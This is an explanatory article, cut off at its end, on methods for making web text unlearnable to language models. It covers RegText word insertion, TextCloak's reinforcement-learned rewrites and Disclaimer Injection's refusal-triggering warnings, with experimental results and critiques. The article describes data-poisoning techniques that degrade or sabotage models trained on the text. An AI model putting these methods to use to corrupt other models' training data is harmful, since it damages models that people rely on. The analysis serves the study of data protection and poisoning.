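# Can data owners make their text unlearnable to language models, and should they?

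## What does it mean to make text unlearnable?

Unlearnable text is text that its publisher has altered so that a language model trained on it learns little or nothing, while people can still read it normally. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of writing, most of it from public web pages. Many people who publish on the web want readers but do not want to supply training data. They can ask crawlers to stay away, but that works only with crawlers that honour the request. Since about 2021, researchers have therefore looked for ways to protect the data by altering it.

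A data owner publishes a text and controls its form before release. A trainer collects published text, with or without permission, and trains a model on it. Protected text is text that the owner has changed so that models learn less from it. Unlearnable text is the extreme case.

### From a web page to a trained model

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. When it reaches an essay on a personal website, it stores the page's HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page. Language model developers commonly start from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages saved this way.

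An extraction tool then turns the HTML into plain text and discards menus, styling and hidden elements. These tools differ considerably in what they keep. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three standard extractors over the same pages and then applied the same filters. Only 39% of the pages that survived under any extractor did so under more than one. Some trainers have replaced fixed rules with a small language model that picks out each page's main content, as *AICC* (2025) describes for its corpus. So an owner who hides a protective perturbation (a change meant to hinder learning) in the page's code cannot know whether it will reach the model being trained.

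Filtering and deduplication come next, and they remove most of the crawled documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model with a fully published recipe, gives the counts. The developers began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Rules against spam, repetition, excessive symbols and non-English text left 38.8 billion, and removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. After further selection by topic and quality, 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those crawled, contributed to the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many of the discarded documents were repeats. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same sequence for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, with fine-tuned language models as the quality filters.

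Protective marks that look like junk may get the essay filtered out of the training data, which also keeps the model from learning it. Copies are a bigger problem for the owner. When the Olmo 3 developers found a cluster of near-identical documents, they kept the most recently crawled one, so whether the model trains on a protected version or a clean copy can depend on the crawl dates.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, follows. The model predicts each token from those before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ExpShield*, write it as

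$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log f_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where T is the length of the text and f is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token predicted with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and one predicted with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the surprising tokens drive most of the learning.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, often pairs of questions and answers. *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) explains that the loss has the same form as in pretraining but covers only the tokens of the answer, whereas in pretraining it covers most tokens of the text. Most experiments on unlearnable text fine-tune a small open model on a dataset that is largely or wholly protected. In pretraining, one owner's pages are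 a tiny fraction of several trillion tokens, so success in fine-tuning does not show that a method would work in pretraining.

The owner can really act only before release. Deduplication, filtering and privacy-preserving training all need the trainer's cooperation, which is why Liu and colleagues regard changing the text at publication as the owner's most viable option. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) assume that the owner gets one attempt, knows neither the trainer's model nor its settings, and cannot fix anything afterwards. The owner therefore simulates the trainer's fine-tuning on an open model, called a surrogate, and hopes that the effect carries over to the trainer's model.

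Zhao and colleagues put the owner's problem formally:

$$\max_{\tilde D \in \mathcal{C}(D)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{eval}}(f_{\theta^\star}; D_{\text{eval}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^\star = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(f_\theta; \tilde D).$$

D is the original corpus and C(D) the set of altered versions that legitimate readers could still use. The trainer fits a model as well as possible to the altered version D̃. The owner picks the version for which that model makes the most errors on fresh, unaltered test data. (Machine unlearning, despite the name, is something else: there a developer removes the influence of data from a model that has already trained on it.)

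Under the plain definition, a model that "gains nothing" stays where it started, but the formula goes further and favors a model that ends up worse. The literature often conflates these two aims with each other and with two more.

### Four aims and their measures

Suppose the owner only wants to deny the trainer any benefit. Measuring that takes two reference points: the zero-shot score, which is the model's score on a task before any fine-tuning for it, and the score after fine-tuning on the clean text. Zhao and colleagues report both for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

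| Test | Zero-shot | After clean text | After protected text | Share of the gain the trainer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% | 57% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 78% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% | none; the model got worse |

The last column divides the gain over zero-shot from protected text by the gain from clean text. On RACE and MATH, the trainer still gains substantially from protected text. On ARC-Challenge, the protection not only denied the trainer any gain but left the model well below its zero-shot score. The average drop of 17.7 points from clean fine-tuning, across six datasets, hides this difference. The method also used Qwen3-8B as its surrogate, so these conditions favour the owner.

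An owner may instead care about a single passage, such as a private letter or a paid article, and want no model to memorise it. Liu and colleagues say that their owner does not try to make the model better or worse. Researchers usually measure this kind of protection with membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data. They summarise the test's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random outside text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In fine-tuning experiments that started from a model rigged to leak its training data, protection lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.55.

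The 0.95 matters as much as the 0.55, because an AUC near 0.5 on a pretrained model is not by itself evidence of protection. Unprotected text often scores that low too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, ran six published attacks on pretrained models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using ordinary unprotected text, and none did significantly better than 0.5. Stronger attacks do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models for comparison and reached AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699 on models trained for one pass over their data. For one small model, training for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. An AUC near 0.5 also doesn't prove that the model cannot reproduce the passage,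 since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extracting training text.

Liu and colleagues also propose a measure for individual passages, which they call instance exploitation. It compares how predictable a passage is, relative to other texts, under a model trained on it and under one that was not. For example, if the passage ranks in the middle for the model not trained on it but among the most predictable 1% for the model that was, its instance exploitation is ln(0.50/0.01), or about 3.9. A value of zero means that training on the passage did not change its rank.

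Poisoning has a different aim, which is to make a model trained on the published text perform worse or to plant a behaviour in it. The relevant measure is the harm on clean tests, including tests unrelated to the protected text. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates unlearnable data from poisoning mainly by its protective intent. Experimenters can't measure intent with a test score, but they can measure how far the harm spreads beyond the protected material. They need a separate test for planted behaviours, because a model with a backdoor performs normally until its trigger appears.

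Finally, the owner may let the model learn everything in the text and seek only proof that the model used it. A data watermark is a hidden mark in published text that lets the owner test later whether a model trained on it. This statistical test succeeds if a model not trained on the text would very rarely show the signal as strongly as the suspect model does. This aim conflicts with preventing memorisation, since a model that retained nothing of the text would not retain the mark.

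### An idea from image recognition

The term "unlearnable" comes from work on photographs. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) tried to make pictures that look normal to people but are useless for training an image classifier. A classifier learns from its errors, and a large loss produces a large correction. Huang and colleagues added noise that makes each picture trivially easy to classify, so the loss is already close to zero and the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. Noise that made the pictures harder to classify did not stop the learning.

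Their objective is a double minimisation, usually called min-min:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here x is a picture, y is its label, and δ is the noise, which the bound ε keeps too faint to see. The inner step changes the noise and the outer step changes the surrogate's parameters, both to lower the surrogate's loss. The two steps alternate until the surrogate makes almost no mistakes on the noisy pictures.

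A classifier trained on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 94.95% accuracy. With protected training pictures, it reached 19.93%, while guessing gives 10%. When every picture in a class carried the same noise, accuracy fell to 16.42%. That variant works through a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If all the bird pictures used for training share a faint pattern, the classifier can learn that pattern instead of what birds look like, and then it fails on a clean photograph of a bird.

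Those numbers are for training sets in which every picture is protected. When 80% of the pictures had individual noise and the other 20% were clean, accuracy was 86.85%, compared with 84.30% for a classifier trained on the clean pictures alone. The protected pictures added very little, as their owners wanted, but they didn't damage the classifier, which was still good. The trainer would normally be in this position on the open web, where most pages carry no protection.

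Researchers have mostly moved on from the min-min recipe. Huang and colleagues had already found that adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately difficult variants of each picture, brought accuracy back to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) addressed this with a min-min-max objective that takes such training into account. Work on text has since used a different approach because of the properties of text itself.

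### Why text is harder

Nearly all of the early research was on images. The 2025 survey lists about fifty studies, and four of them deal with text, the earliest from 2023.

Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so calculus can be used to find effective noise for a picture in small steps. This doesn't work for a sentence, because a word can only be kept or replaced with another. In *Make Text Unlearnable*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) instead use gradients to estimate which single substitution would lower the loss most, then search through the candidates. They also point out that one changed word can wreck a sentence, as when "I love you" becomes "I the you", while a faint change to a picture is invisible.

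Shortcuts are also harder to build for models fine-tuned to write answers or solve problems. A classifier's training data has a handful of labels, and the owner can add a telltale word to the examples for each one, but the training data for these models has no fixed set of labels.

The largest difficulty is that a pretrained model has already learned the language and a good deal about the subject. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with faces. Their noise made 50 people nearly unrecognisable to a classifier (16% accuracy, against 86% for everyone else). But a system that had learned general facial features from thousands of unprotected people could still judge well whether two photographs showed the same one of the 50. A language model also has general features before fine-tuning begins. Qwen3-8B answered 78.7% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly before training on any of the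 owner's text, and changing that text cannot remove this knowledge from the starting model.

It also breaks the link that min-min relied on between low training loss and harm to the model. Zhao and colleagues argue that text that is easy to learn need not hurt a model with so much prior knowledge. In their comparison, the older perturbation methods lowered the model's score by fewer than three points on average. Zhang and Sun also consider earlier perturbations often ineffective on current models. Zhao and colleagues therefore fine-tune the surrogate on candidate texts and directly measure how badly it then does on clean questions.

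### Learning a text and reading it

Learning changes a model's parameters, but a model can also read a text without learning from it. This happens when someone pastes the essay into a chatbot, or when an assistant with web search fetches the page to answer a question. The essay is then part of the input, and the parameters don't change. The model can summarise or quote the essay even if it never trained on it.

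Unlearnable text offers no defence against this, and the usual requirements make such a defence harder to build. The text must keep its meaning for people, and current models are good at extracting meaning from whatever people can read. Zhao and colleagues even use language models to enforce readability, penalising a rewrite if one model's numerical representation of it drifts too far from that of the original, or if it becomes much less predictable to another model. When three people and three language models rated samples for usefulness to human readers on a three-point scale, the protected text averaged 2.91 and the clean text 2.99.

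Text cloaks, which show readers the real text but give scrapers something else in the page's code, are a partial exception, because a search assistant that takes its text from the code also gets the substitute. Altered wording has no such effect. Making text unlearnable at least addresses a newspaper's worry that next year's models will absorb its archive, but, cloaks aside, it does nothing to stop an assistant from reading this morning's article and retelling it to someone who would otherwise have visited the site.

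## Can changing the words stop a model from learning a task?

When an owner changes the words of a text, an extraction tool that discards the page's code won't remove the change, because it is part of the text the trainer collects. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several ways to choose the changes. In nearly all of their experiments, they fine-tune a model on labelled examples, such as a review with its sentiment or a question with its answer. The owner alters the review or the question and leaves the label or the answer alone.

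### A code that the classifier learns instead

Li and colleagues started from the min-min recipe that Huang and colleagues had used for pictures. Their search for the one replacement word that lowers the loss most works on embeddings, the vectors by which a language model represents words. The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's vector shows which direction lowers the loss, so the best replacement is approximately

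$$s^\star = \arg\min_{s}\ e_s^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_w}\mathcal{L}(x,y),$$

where w is the current word, e_s is the embedding of a candidate replacement s, and L(x, y) is the loss on text x with label y. One pass forward and back through the network gives the gradients for every position, and one matrix multiplication ranks every candidate at every position.

For film reviews, the search accepted only replacements whose embeddings were similar to the original word's. The threshold was loose enough to allow "award-winning" in place of "charming", and in one review the search changed a film's "lightness" to "commander-in-chief". A stricter threshold replaced "charming" with "lovely", but it made the search much slower and left the text easier to learn from. The search had no similarity requirement for news articles and reading passages, yet a single round still took more than ten hours for 1,000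 question-and-answer pairs.

Most of this computation was unnecessary. On both classification datasets, the best replacements came from the first round, which Li and colleagues ran against an untrained network with random parameters. In that round, different labels had no replacement words in common. For each category of news article, five words accounted for at least 91% of the replacements. The words were in effect a code for the labels, with some standing for sports and others for business. In the reading passages, every replacement was within one word of the correct answer.

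So they wrote simpler codes by hand. They ended each positive review with an exclamation mark and each negative one with an at sign, and in reading passages they put a symbol around the answer. BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained models that are tiny by current standards (110 and 125 million parameters), learned the marks and little else. As with the pictures, the loss soon came close to zero, and BERT stopped updating after about 250 training steps.

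Li and colleagues tested training sets in which only some of the data carried the code. For the film reviews, they started with a clean 5% of the training set and added the other 95% either clean or marked. The clean reviews raised accuracy by 6 points and the marked ones by 1, so the marked reviews were nearly useless for training. For reading comprehension, they started with a clean 20%. Adding the rest clean raised the score by 12 points, but adding it marked lowered the score by 9.

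Li and colleagues also marked a single category, putting the letter "a" into every article labelled as world news. The resulting model recognised 1.5% of unmarked world-news articles and 93% of unmarked articles in the other categories. It had probably learned that an article without the mark was about something else. They suggest that people could protect a sensitive category together by agreeing on a symbol to mark it.

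The code works only if the owners know which labels the trainer will use. An exclamation mark after every positive review doesn't reveal the label if the trainer is sorting reviews by genre. The mark is also easy to delete. Li and colleagues worry most about techniques for removing biased features, but argue that the existing ones mostly require the trainer to know in advance what bias to look for.

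### Choosing the words by counting

Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2025), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, dispensed with gradients and surrogate models. Their method, RegText, counts words in the owner's dataset, finds those that go with one label, and inserts them into texts that already have that label. It ranks each word w for each label y by

$$\text{score}(w,y) = \log_2\frac{p(w,y)^k}{p(w)\,p(y)} \;-\; \lambda \log_2(1+F_w), \qquad k=3,\ \lambda=2.$$

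Here p(w) is the share of all words in the dataset that are w, p(y) is the share that occur in texts labelled y, p(w, y) is the share that are both, and F_w is the number of times w occurs. The first term is a version of pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. The exponent k reduces that measure's bias towards words that occur only once. The second term penalises frequent words. The idea is to skip words such as "good", which express an opinion, and find words such as "Nolan", a director's name that happens to appear in favourable reviews.

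For a toy example, take 10,000 words of film reviews, half of them in positive reviews, and score four words for the positive label:

| Word | Uses | Uses in positive reviews | First term | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| movie | 200 | 100 | −13.29 | 15.30 | −28.59 |
| a name used once | 1 | 1 | −25.58 | 2.00 | −27.58 |
| good | 100 | 90 | −12.74 | 13.32 | −26.06 |
| Nolan | 10 | 10 | −18.93 | 6.92 | −25.85 |

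"Nolan" wins, though only narrowly over "good". The algebra shows why. If a word occurs F times, c of them under the label, then with k = 3 and λ = 2 the score simplifies to

$$3\log_2\frac{c}{F} \;+\; 2\log_2\frac{F}{1+F} \;-\; \log_2(N\,N_y),$$

where N is the number of words in the dataset and N_y the number under the label. The last term is the same for every word with that label. The middle term is close to zero for any word that occurs more than a few times. What remains is the share of the word's uses that fall under the label. At these settings the frequency penalty almost exactly cancels the effect of the exponent, so the score barely depends on frequency, although Java and colleagues describe the penalty as the part that picks out rare words. Uncommon words still do well, because names and odd terms often occur under one label only, while common words turn up everywhere.

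RegText inserts the winning words at random positions. In the examples that Java and colleagues print, a 25-word news item about Formula One contains "piston" twice, and a scathing film review contains "boll" twice, probably from the name of the director Uwe Boll. They give the insertion rate as 1% of a text's words, but two words in 25 suggests a rate closer to 10%. They call the insertions imperceptible based on automatic similarity scores, but a person reading the Formula One item would notice them. The automatic measurements also differ between versions of the paper. The reported rate of new grammatical errors in film reviews is 4.01% in the 2024 preprint and 15.9% in the published version.

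They fine-tuned six models on three sets of labelled text: film reviews (IMDb), news articles (AG News), and a mixture of ten classification tasks from the Natural Instructions collection. Each cell below shows two changes from the zero-shot score in percentage points, the first after fine-tuning on clean text and the second after fine-tuning on RegText.

| Model | IMDb | AG News | Natural Instructions |
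|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium Instruct | +2.2 / −5.8 | +12.3 / −10.7 | +35.4 / +26.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +9.5 / −3.5 | +28.0 / −11.0 | +50.6 / +42.5 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | +2.3 / −20.7 | +8.0 / −10.0 | +15.2 / +7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +23.8 / +9.1 | +56.5 / +3.5 | +31.3 / +12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | +9.4 / −0.6 | +41.0 / +5.0 | +7.3 / −7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.2 / −4.1 | +20.1 / +5.6 | +8.4 / +4.2 |

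In half of the eighteen cases, the model ended up below its zero-shot score. On Natural Instructions only one model did, and the other five kept between 40% and 84% of the gain that clean text gave them. The test tasks there differed from the training tasks, so part of what the models learned was probably how to follow instructions and phrase an answer, and a stray word such as "piston" does not prevent that. Java and colleagues give a similar explanation for why models without earlier instruction training often lost less, which is that these models still had to learn the format.

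One control inserts random words from the dataset at the same positions as RegText's words. On Natural Instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gained 31.3 points from clean text, 20.3 from text with random words and 12.5 from RegText. Random words therefore gave more than half of RegText's protection. The choice of words mattered more for the Instruct version of the model, where the corresponding changes were +7.3, +2.9 and −7.5 points.

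Java and colleagues then tried to undo the protection. Randomly swapping words for synonyms and adding spelling mistakes before training raised Llama-3.1-8B's gain from 12.5 to 18.5 points, compared with 29.4 points for clean text altered the same way. Putting correct examples in the prompt did not repair a model already trained on RegText. With eight examples, the model scored 60.4% without fine-tuning and 36.2% after fine-tuning on RegText. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help either. They report that the results depend heavily on where the random insertions fall. The method also currently splits text at spaces, so it would not carry over directly to Chinese or Japanese.

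Their comparison with the older gradient search is biased towards RegText. The search was too slow to run on everything, so for AG News they used it to alter only 3,200 of 96,000 training texts. With the rest left clean, their finding that the search hardly hindered learning was almost inevitable. They also did not compare RegText with the hand-made marks, which take almost no effort to apply.

### Training a model to write the protected version

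A question with a free-form answer has no label to plant a code for. TextCloak, the method of Zhao and colleagues, therefore hands the problem to a language model. This rewriter, which starts as Llama-3-8B, takes a batch of questions and rewords them. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, then favours the rewrites that do most harm to a surrogate. The objective has two levels:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{eval}}(g_{\psi^\star};D_{\text{val}})\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \psi^\star=\arg\min_{\psi}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(g_\psi;\tilde B),$$

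$$\text{subject to}\quad S_{\text{sem}}\ge 0.9,\qquad S_{\text{nat}}\ge 0.9.$$

This is the owner's general problem again, with the surrogate g in place of the trainer's model, fine-tuned on the rewritten batch B̃. The owner adjusts the rewriter's parameters φ, and D_val is a set of clean validation questions. S_sem measures meaning: it is the average cosine similarity between numerical representations of the original and rewritten examples. S_nat measures fluency by comparing how predictable the two versions are to GPT-2, an old and small language model:

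$$S_{\text{nat}}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\text{PPL}(u_i)}{\text{PPL}(\tilde u_i)}\Big\}.$$

The batch has b examples, u_i and ũ_i are the two versions of example i together with its answer, and PPL is perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text.

In each round, the rewriter produces four versions of a batch. For each version, a fresh copy of the surrogate takes one fine-tuning step and then answers clean questions, usually eight. The reward is the surrogate's loss on those questions, minus a penalty if the version falls below either threshold. The rewriter is then trained to make versions that score above the average of the four more often, and the others less often. Training took between about 1.5 and 20 hours per dataset on one data-centre graphics card, and rewriting a whole dataset of up to 1,200 questions afterwards took less than ten minutes. A single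 step and eight questions only roughly approximate a real training run, so the effect was far from certain to survive full fine-tuning.

On some tasks it clearly did. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, the model that also served as the surrogate, with RegText from the same comparison alongside:

| Test | Zero-shot | Clean | TextCloak | RegText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 | 91.3 |
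| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 | 64.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 | 79.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 | 48.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| RACE (reading) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 51.7 | 67.6 |

The average after TextCloak is below the zero-shot average only because of ARC-Challenge and MedQA. Over the other four tests, the zero-shot average is 51.9, the clean average 64.3 and the protected average 57.8, so the trainer keeps almost half of the benefit. The model still gains on MATH, RACE and MMLU-Pro, but the MMLU-Pro gain is so small that it could be noise, since scores on that test had a standard deviation of 5.9 points over three runs. HumanEval had only 32 test problems, so the difference between 72.9 and 74.0 is less than one problem.

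RegText lowered the average score by 1.8 points, while adding five random tokens to the end of each question lowered it by 2.7. RegText was designed for tasks with a few fixed labels, and most of these tests have none, so its failure here does not contradict its earlier results on film reviews. On MATH, though, the two methods differ by less than a point, which is smaller than the variation between runs.

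Zhao and colleagues also used the rewriter to paraphrase text before any reinforcement learning. The ARC-Challenge score was 81.8% with paraphrasing alone and 42.7% with the full method in the same experiment, so most of the protection came from the simulated training. On MATH, the difference was small, with 36.3% for paraphrasing alone and 34.5% for the full method. Surprisingly, dropping the requirement to preserve meaning weakened the full method's protection, raising its ARC-Challenge score to 73.0%, and also reduced the text's similarity to the original to 0.48. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the constraints keep the rewriter from exploiting flaws in its reward.

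#### Transfer to other models

The results on models other than the surrogate matter more to an owner. Zhao and colleagues report 24 combinations of such a model and a test, and in all of them training on the protected text gave a lower score than training on clean text. In 10 of them the model ended below its zero-shot score, but in the other 14 it still improved. Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of the surrogate, dropped from a zero-shot 44.5% to 16.5% on MMLU-Pro, but on ARC-Challenge it ended at 81.1%, slightly above its zero-shot score.

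These numbers are hard to interpret. Phi-4 scored 18.6% zero-shot on ARC-Challenge, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model was presumably failing to answer in the expected form, and part of its gain from fine-tuning came from learning that form. On RACE, Phi-4 scored 6 to 16 points higher after fine-tuning on text altered by any of the other six perturbations, including random tokens, than after fine-tuning on clean text. It's hard to see how random tokens could help a model learn reading comprehension better than clean text does.

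Random tokens also sometimes lowered scores more than TextCloak did. Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.7% on ARC-Challenge after TextCloak and 51.2% after five random tokens were added to the end of each question. For Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, the figures were 16.5% and 12.3%. Fine-tuning on about 1,200 examples can evidently go badly wrong for reasons that have little to do with careful wording. TextCloak's advantage is that it lowers scores more consistently and keeps the text in fluent English.

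#### Attempts to undo it

Zhao and colleagues tried to defeat the protection by lowercasing the text, removing punctuation, stripping spaces, paraphrasing and adversarial training. Adversarial training weakened the protection the most and removing punctuation the least, but much of it survived every method. The protection was strongest when the trainer fine-tuned only a short learned prompt, and weaker when the trainer updated all of the model's parameters, which a well-funded trainer can afford to do.

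They also diluted the protected questions, using a training set of 1,000 in which 20% were protected ARC-Challenge questions and 80% were clean ones from a similar dataset. The score on ARC-Challenge fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. In the same experiment with medical questions, the MedQA score fell from 62.7% to 32.0% (guessing would score about 25%). When the clean questions came from the same dataset as the protected ones, the scores fell to 49.2% on ARC-Challenge and 31.3% on MedQA.

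### Warnings that push a model towards refusal

Data owners can also exploit the training that teaches most chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Zhang and Sun's method, Disclaimer Injection, puts a warning before each question and leaves the answer unchanged. They had GPT-5.1 write 50 stern sentences of 50 to 100 characters and chose one at random for each training example. A question about what happens if you rub an old lamp might follow "This product may cause serious injury if used without professional guidance." The method needs no surrogate model, gradients or knowledge of the labels.

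Zhang and Sun base their explanation on the observation that a small classifier, given only a safety-trained model's internal activity, could tell hazardous requests from ordinary ones about 91% of the time. They reason that if a warning makes the internal activity for an ordinary question resemble that for a hazardous one, fine-tuning will teach the model to route ordinary questions through the parts that handle refusals. They call this "alignment hijacking".

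To test the idea, they skipped one layer of the network at a time and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed:

$$\xi(l) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_\theta^{(-l)}\big),$$

where p_θ is the normal distribution over next tokens, p_θ with the superscript (−l) is the distribution with layer l skipped, and D_KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In a normally fine-tuned model, certain layers made almost no difference on ordinary questions. In the model that had trained on protected text, the same layers mattered at every step. Zhang and Sun then transplanted those layers into the normal model. It began to fail on the fine-tuned task and stayed largely unaffected on unrelated questions.

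The transplant is good evidence that the damage is in those layers, but weaker evidence that refusal is the cause. The paper's example of a protected model's output isn't a refusal. When asked which country *Torpedo Bay* was filmed in, the model calls it a 2014 New Zealand drama and names a director, while the normally trained model answers Italy and France.

They measured the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four sets of questions, using GPT-5.1 to judge whether each answer agreed with the reference. The last column follows from the two before it:

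| Test | Accuracy after unprotected text | Accuracy after protected text | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 39.68% | 4.01% | 90% |
| SimpleQuestions | 55.30% | 26.53% | 52% |
| HotpotQA | 63.39% | 38.41% | 39% |
| TruthfulQA | 60.97% | 41.46% | 32% |

On HotpotQA, the protected score is 39% lower than the unprotected one. Zhang and Sun call this a 65% drop, but 65% is how much higher the unprotected score is than the protected one. They give no zero-shot scores, so we can't tell whether the models learned nothing or got worse. On FreshQA they probably got worse, because a model of this kind should be able to answer more than one question in 25 without fine-tuning.

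Their comparison also lacks the most important control, an equally long and equally irrelevant sentence without a warning. They compare against BAE and Seq2Sick, two methods for fooling a trained model with altered inputs, which changed accuracy by about five points at most. Five random tokens affected some models in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, so an irrelevant sentence alone might account for part of the effect.

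Zhang and Sun conclude from one experiment that the method does not need existing safety behaviour, although they also list dependence on safety training as its main limitation, since a model without such training may not react to warnings. In the experiment, they took the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has had no safety training, continued its pretraining on protected text, and then gave it standard alignment training. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 29.14%, compared with 56.51% after the same procedure on unprotected text. This relative drop of 48% is larger than the 32% for the model that already had safety training. The result would be good for data owners, but it is hard to reconcile with the hijacking account, because the model had no refusal behaviour to hijack when it was trained on the warnings. The later alignment training may have interacted with what the model had learned from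 the warnings, or the warnings may work in some more ordinary way.

The method also worked in the other conditions Zhang and Sun tried, including Malay and Chinese versions of TruthfulQA, full fine-tuning, and models from several families with up to 70 billion parameters. When they had a language model paraphrase every training example, the results changed by less than 3%. But they told it to preserve the meaning, and a faithful paraphrase keeps the warning in front of the question. A trainer who suspected that the text had been altered would ask the paraphraser to delete irrelevant sentences.

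Such a trainer would have good reason to be suspicious, because the insertions are visible. A question about film locations that opens with a notice about injury looks strange to a person, and a set of 50 sentences repeated across thousands of examples is easy to find by counting. In the January 2026 preprint, Zhang and Sun illustrated the method with a sentence offering ways to create acid rain, which is closer to a dangerous request than to a disclaimer. Few owners would want it on their website. The published version uses the product warning instead and has the same main results.

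### Withholding a benefit or doing harm

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the marked film reviews did little more than deny the trainer a benefit. In those by Zhao and colleagues, a trainer with 800 clean questions and 200 protected ones would have scored about 50 points higher on ARC-Challenge by leaving out the protected questions. Text that only withheld its contents could not cause this loss, so TextCloak is damaging both what the model could do before fine-tuning and what the clean questions would have taught it.

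It isn't clear how this works. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to shortcuts, and their example is a mathematics problem with a small cue added, "After locating the other endpoint". That explanation fits a dataset in which every question has such a cue, but it fits less well when 80% of the questions have none, because the model then has to learn to answer without cues to do well on most of its training data. The researchers don't report what the wrong answers looked like, so we can't tell whether the model lost its knowledge of school science or stopped giving its answers in the required form. A trainer could repair the second problem much more easily. They also don't report scores on unrelated tasks, although they state that training on the protected text makes models worse only at the protected task.

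The trainer would see no warning during training that the text is protected. In the RegText experiments, most models reached 97% to 100% accuracy on the protected training data, and GPT-4o-mini's loss fell faster than it did on clean text. Setting aside part of the scraped data as a validation set might not help, because the same inserted words would reveal the answers there too. To detect the problem, the trainer needs clean questions from another source. These are easy to get for common tasks, and anyone who ran a public science test before and after fine-tuning would see the score collapse.

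A competent trainer would then throw the new model away and look for the cause, for example by leaving out one data source at a time. If the search succeeds, the trainer removes the owner's text from the training set, which is what the owner wanted. If the trainer never checks, people will use a broken model. On MATH, by contrast, the trainer sees a large rise and has no reason to suspect that clean text would have raised the score by another four points. So TextCloak is easiest to detect where it works best, and the trainer still gets most of the data's value when it goes unnoticed.

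Zhao and colleagues warn that the technique could degrade legitimate models if someone applied it to shared data, and Zhang and Sun warn that it could be used for sabotage.

### Most web pages are not questions with answers

Zhao and colleagues have in mind owners of community question-and-answer posts, course materials and clinical records. Their experiments reasonably match the situation of a publisher of exam questions, who controls the questions, knows the answers, and can guess that a trainer will want a model that answers similar questions.

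An essay has no such structure, so there is no label for a code to reveal. When a trainer fine-tunes on the answers alone, the model uses the altered question only as context for predicting a clean target. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the inserted "piston" along with everything else, and it still gets practice on all the surrounding sentences. A warning at the top of a long article may have little influence on how the model predicts the fortieth paragraph, but nobody has reported testing that. The one experiment here that involved continued pretraining used text from a single source, rather than one website's share of a pretraining corpus, and measured the result on benchmark questions.

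A trainer could first turn the essay into questions and answers, probably using another language model. These would be in that model's words, so the owner's careful phrasing might not survive.

TextCloak also needs clean validation questions for the task the owner wants to spoil. The publisher of a medical question bank can hold back a few hundred of its questions. But someone who writes an essay on local history doesn't know whether a trainer will use it to teach a model facts about the town, a prose style, or just English in general, and so has no definite task to write validation questions for.

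## Can hidden characters and special fonts protect a passage?

A local history writer may not want a chatbot to recite their essay, even if they aren't trying to make models worse at any particular task. Liu and colleagues designed ExpShield for owners like this. It hides extra characters among the visible words without changing them, so that a model trained on the page memorises the passage less well. Two text cloaks, the web fonts ShieldFont and Sans AI, go further by keeping the real wording out of the page's code.

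### Breaking up the words a model would memorise

ExpShield has two constraints. If x is the original text and x̃ the published one, then

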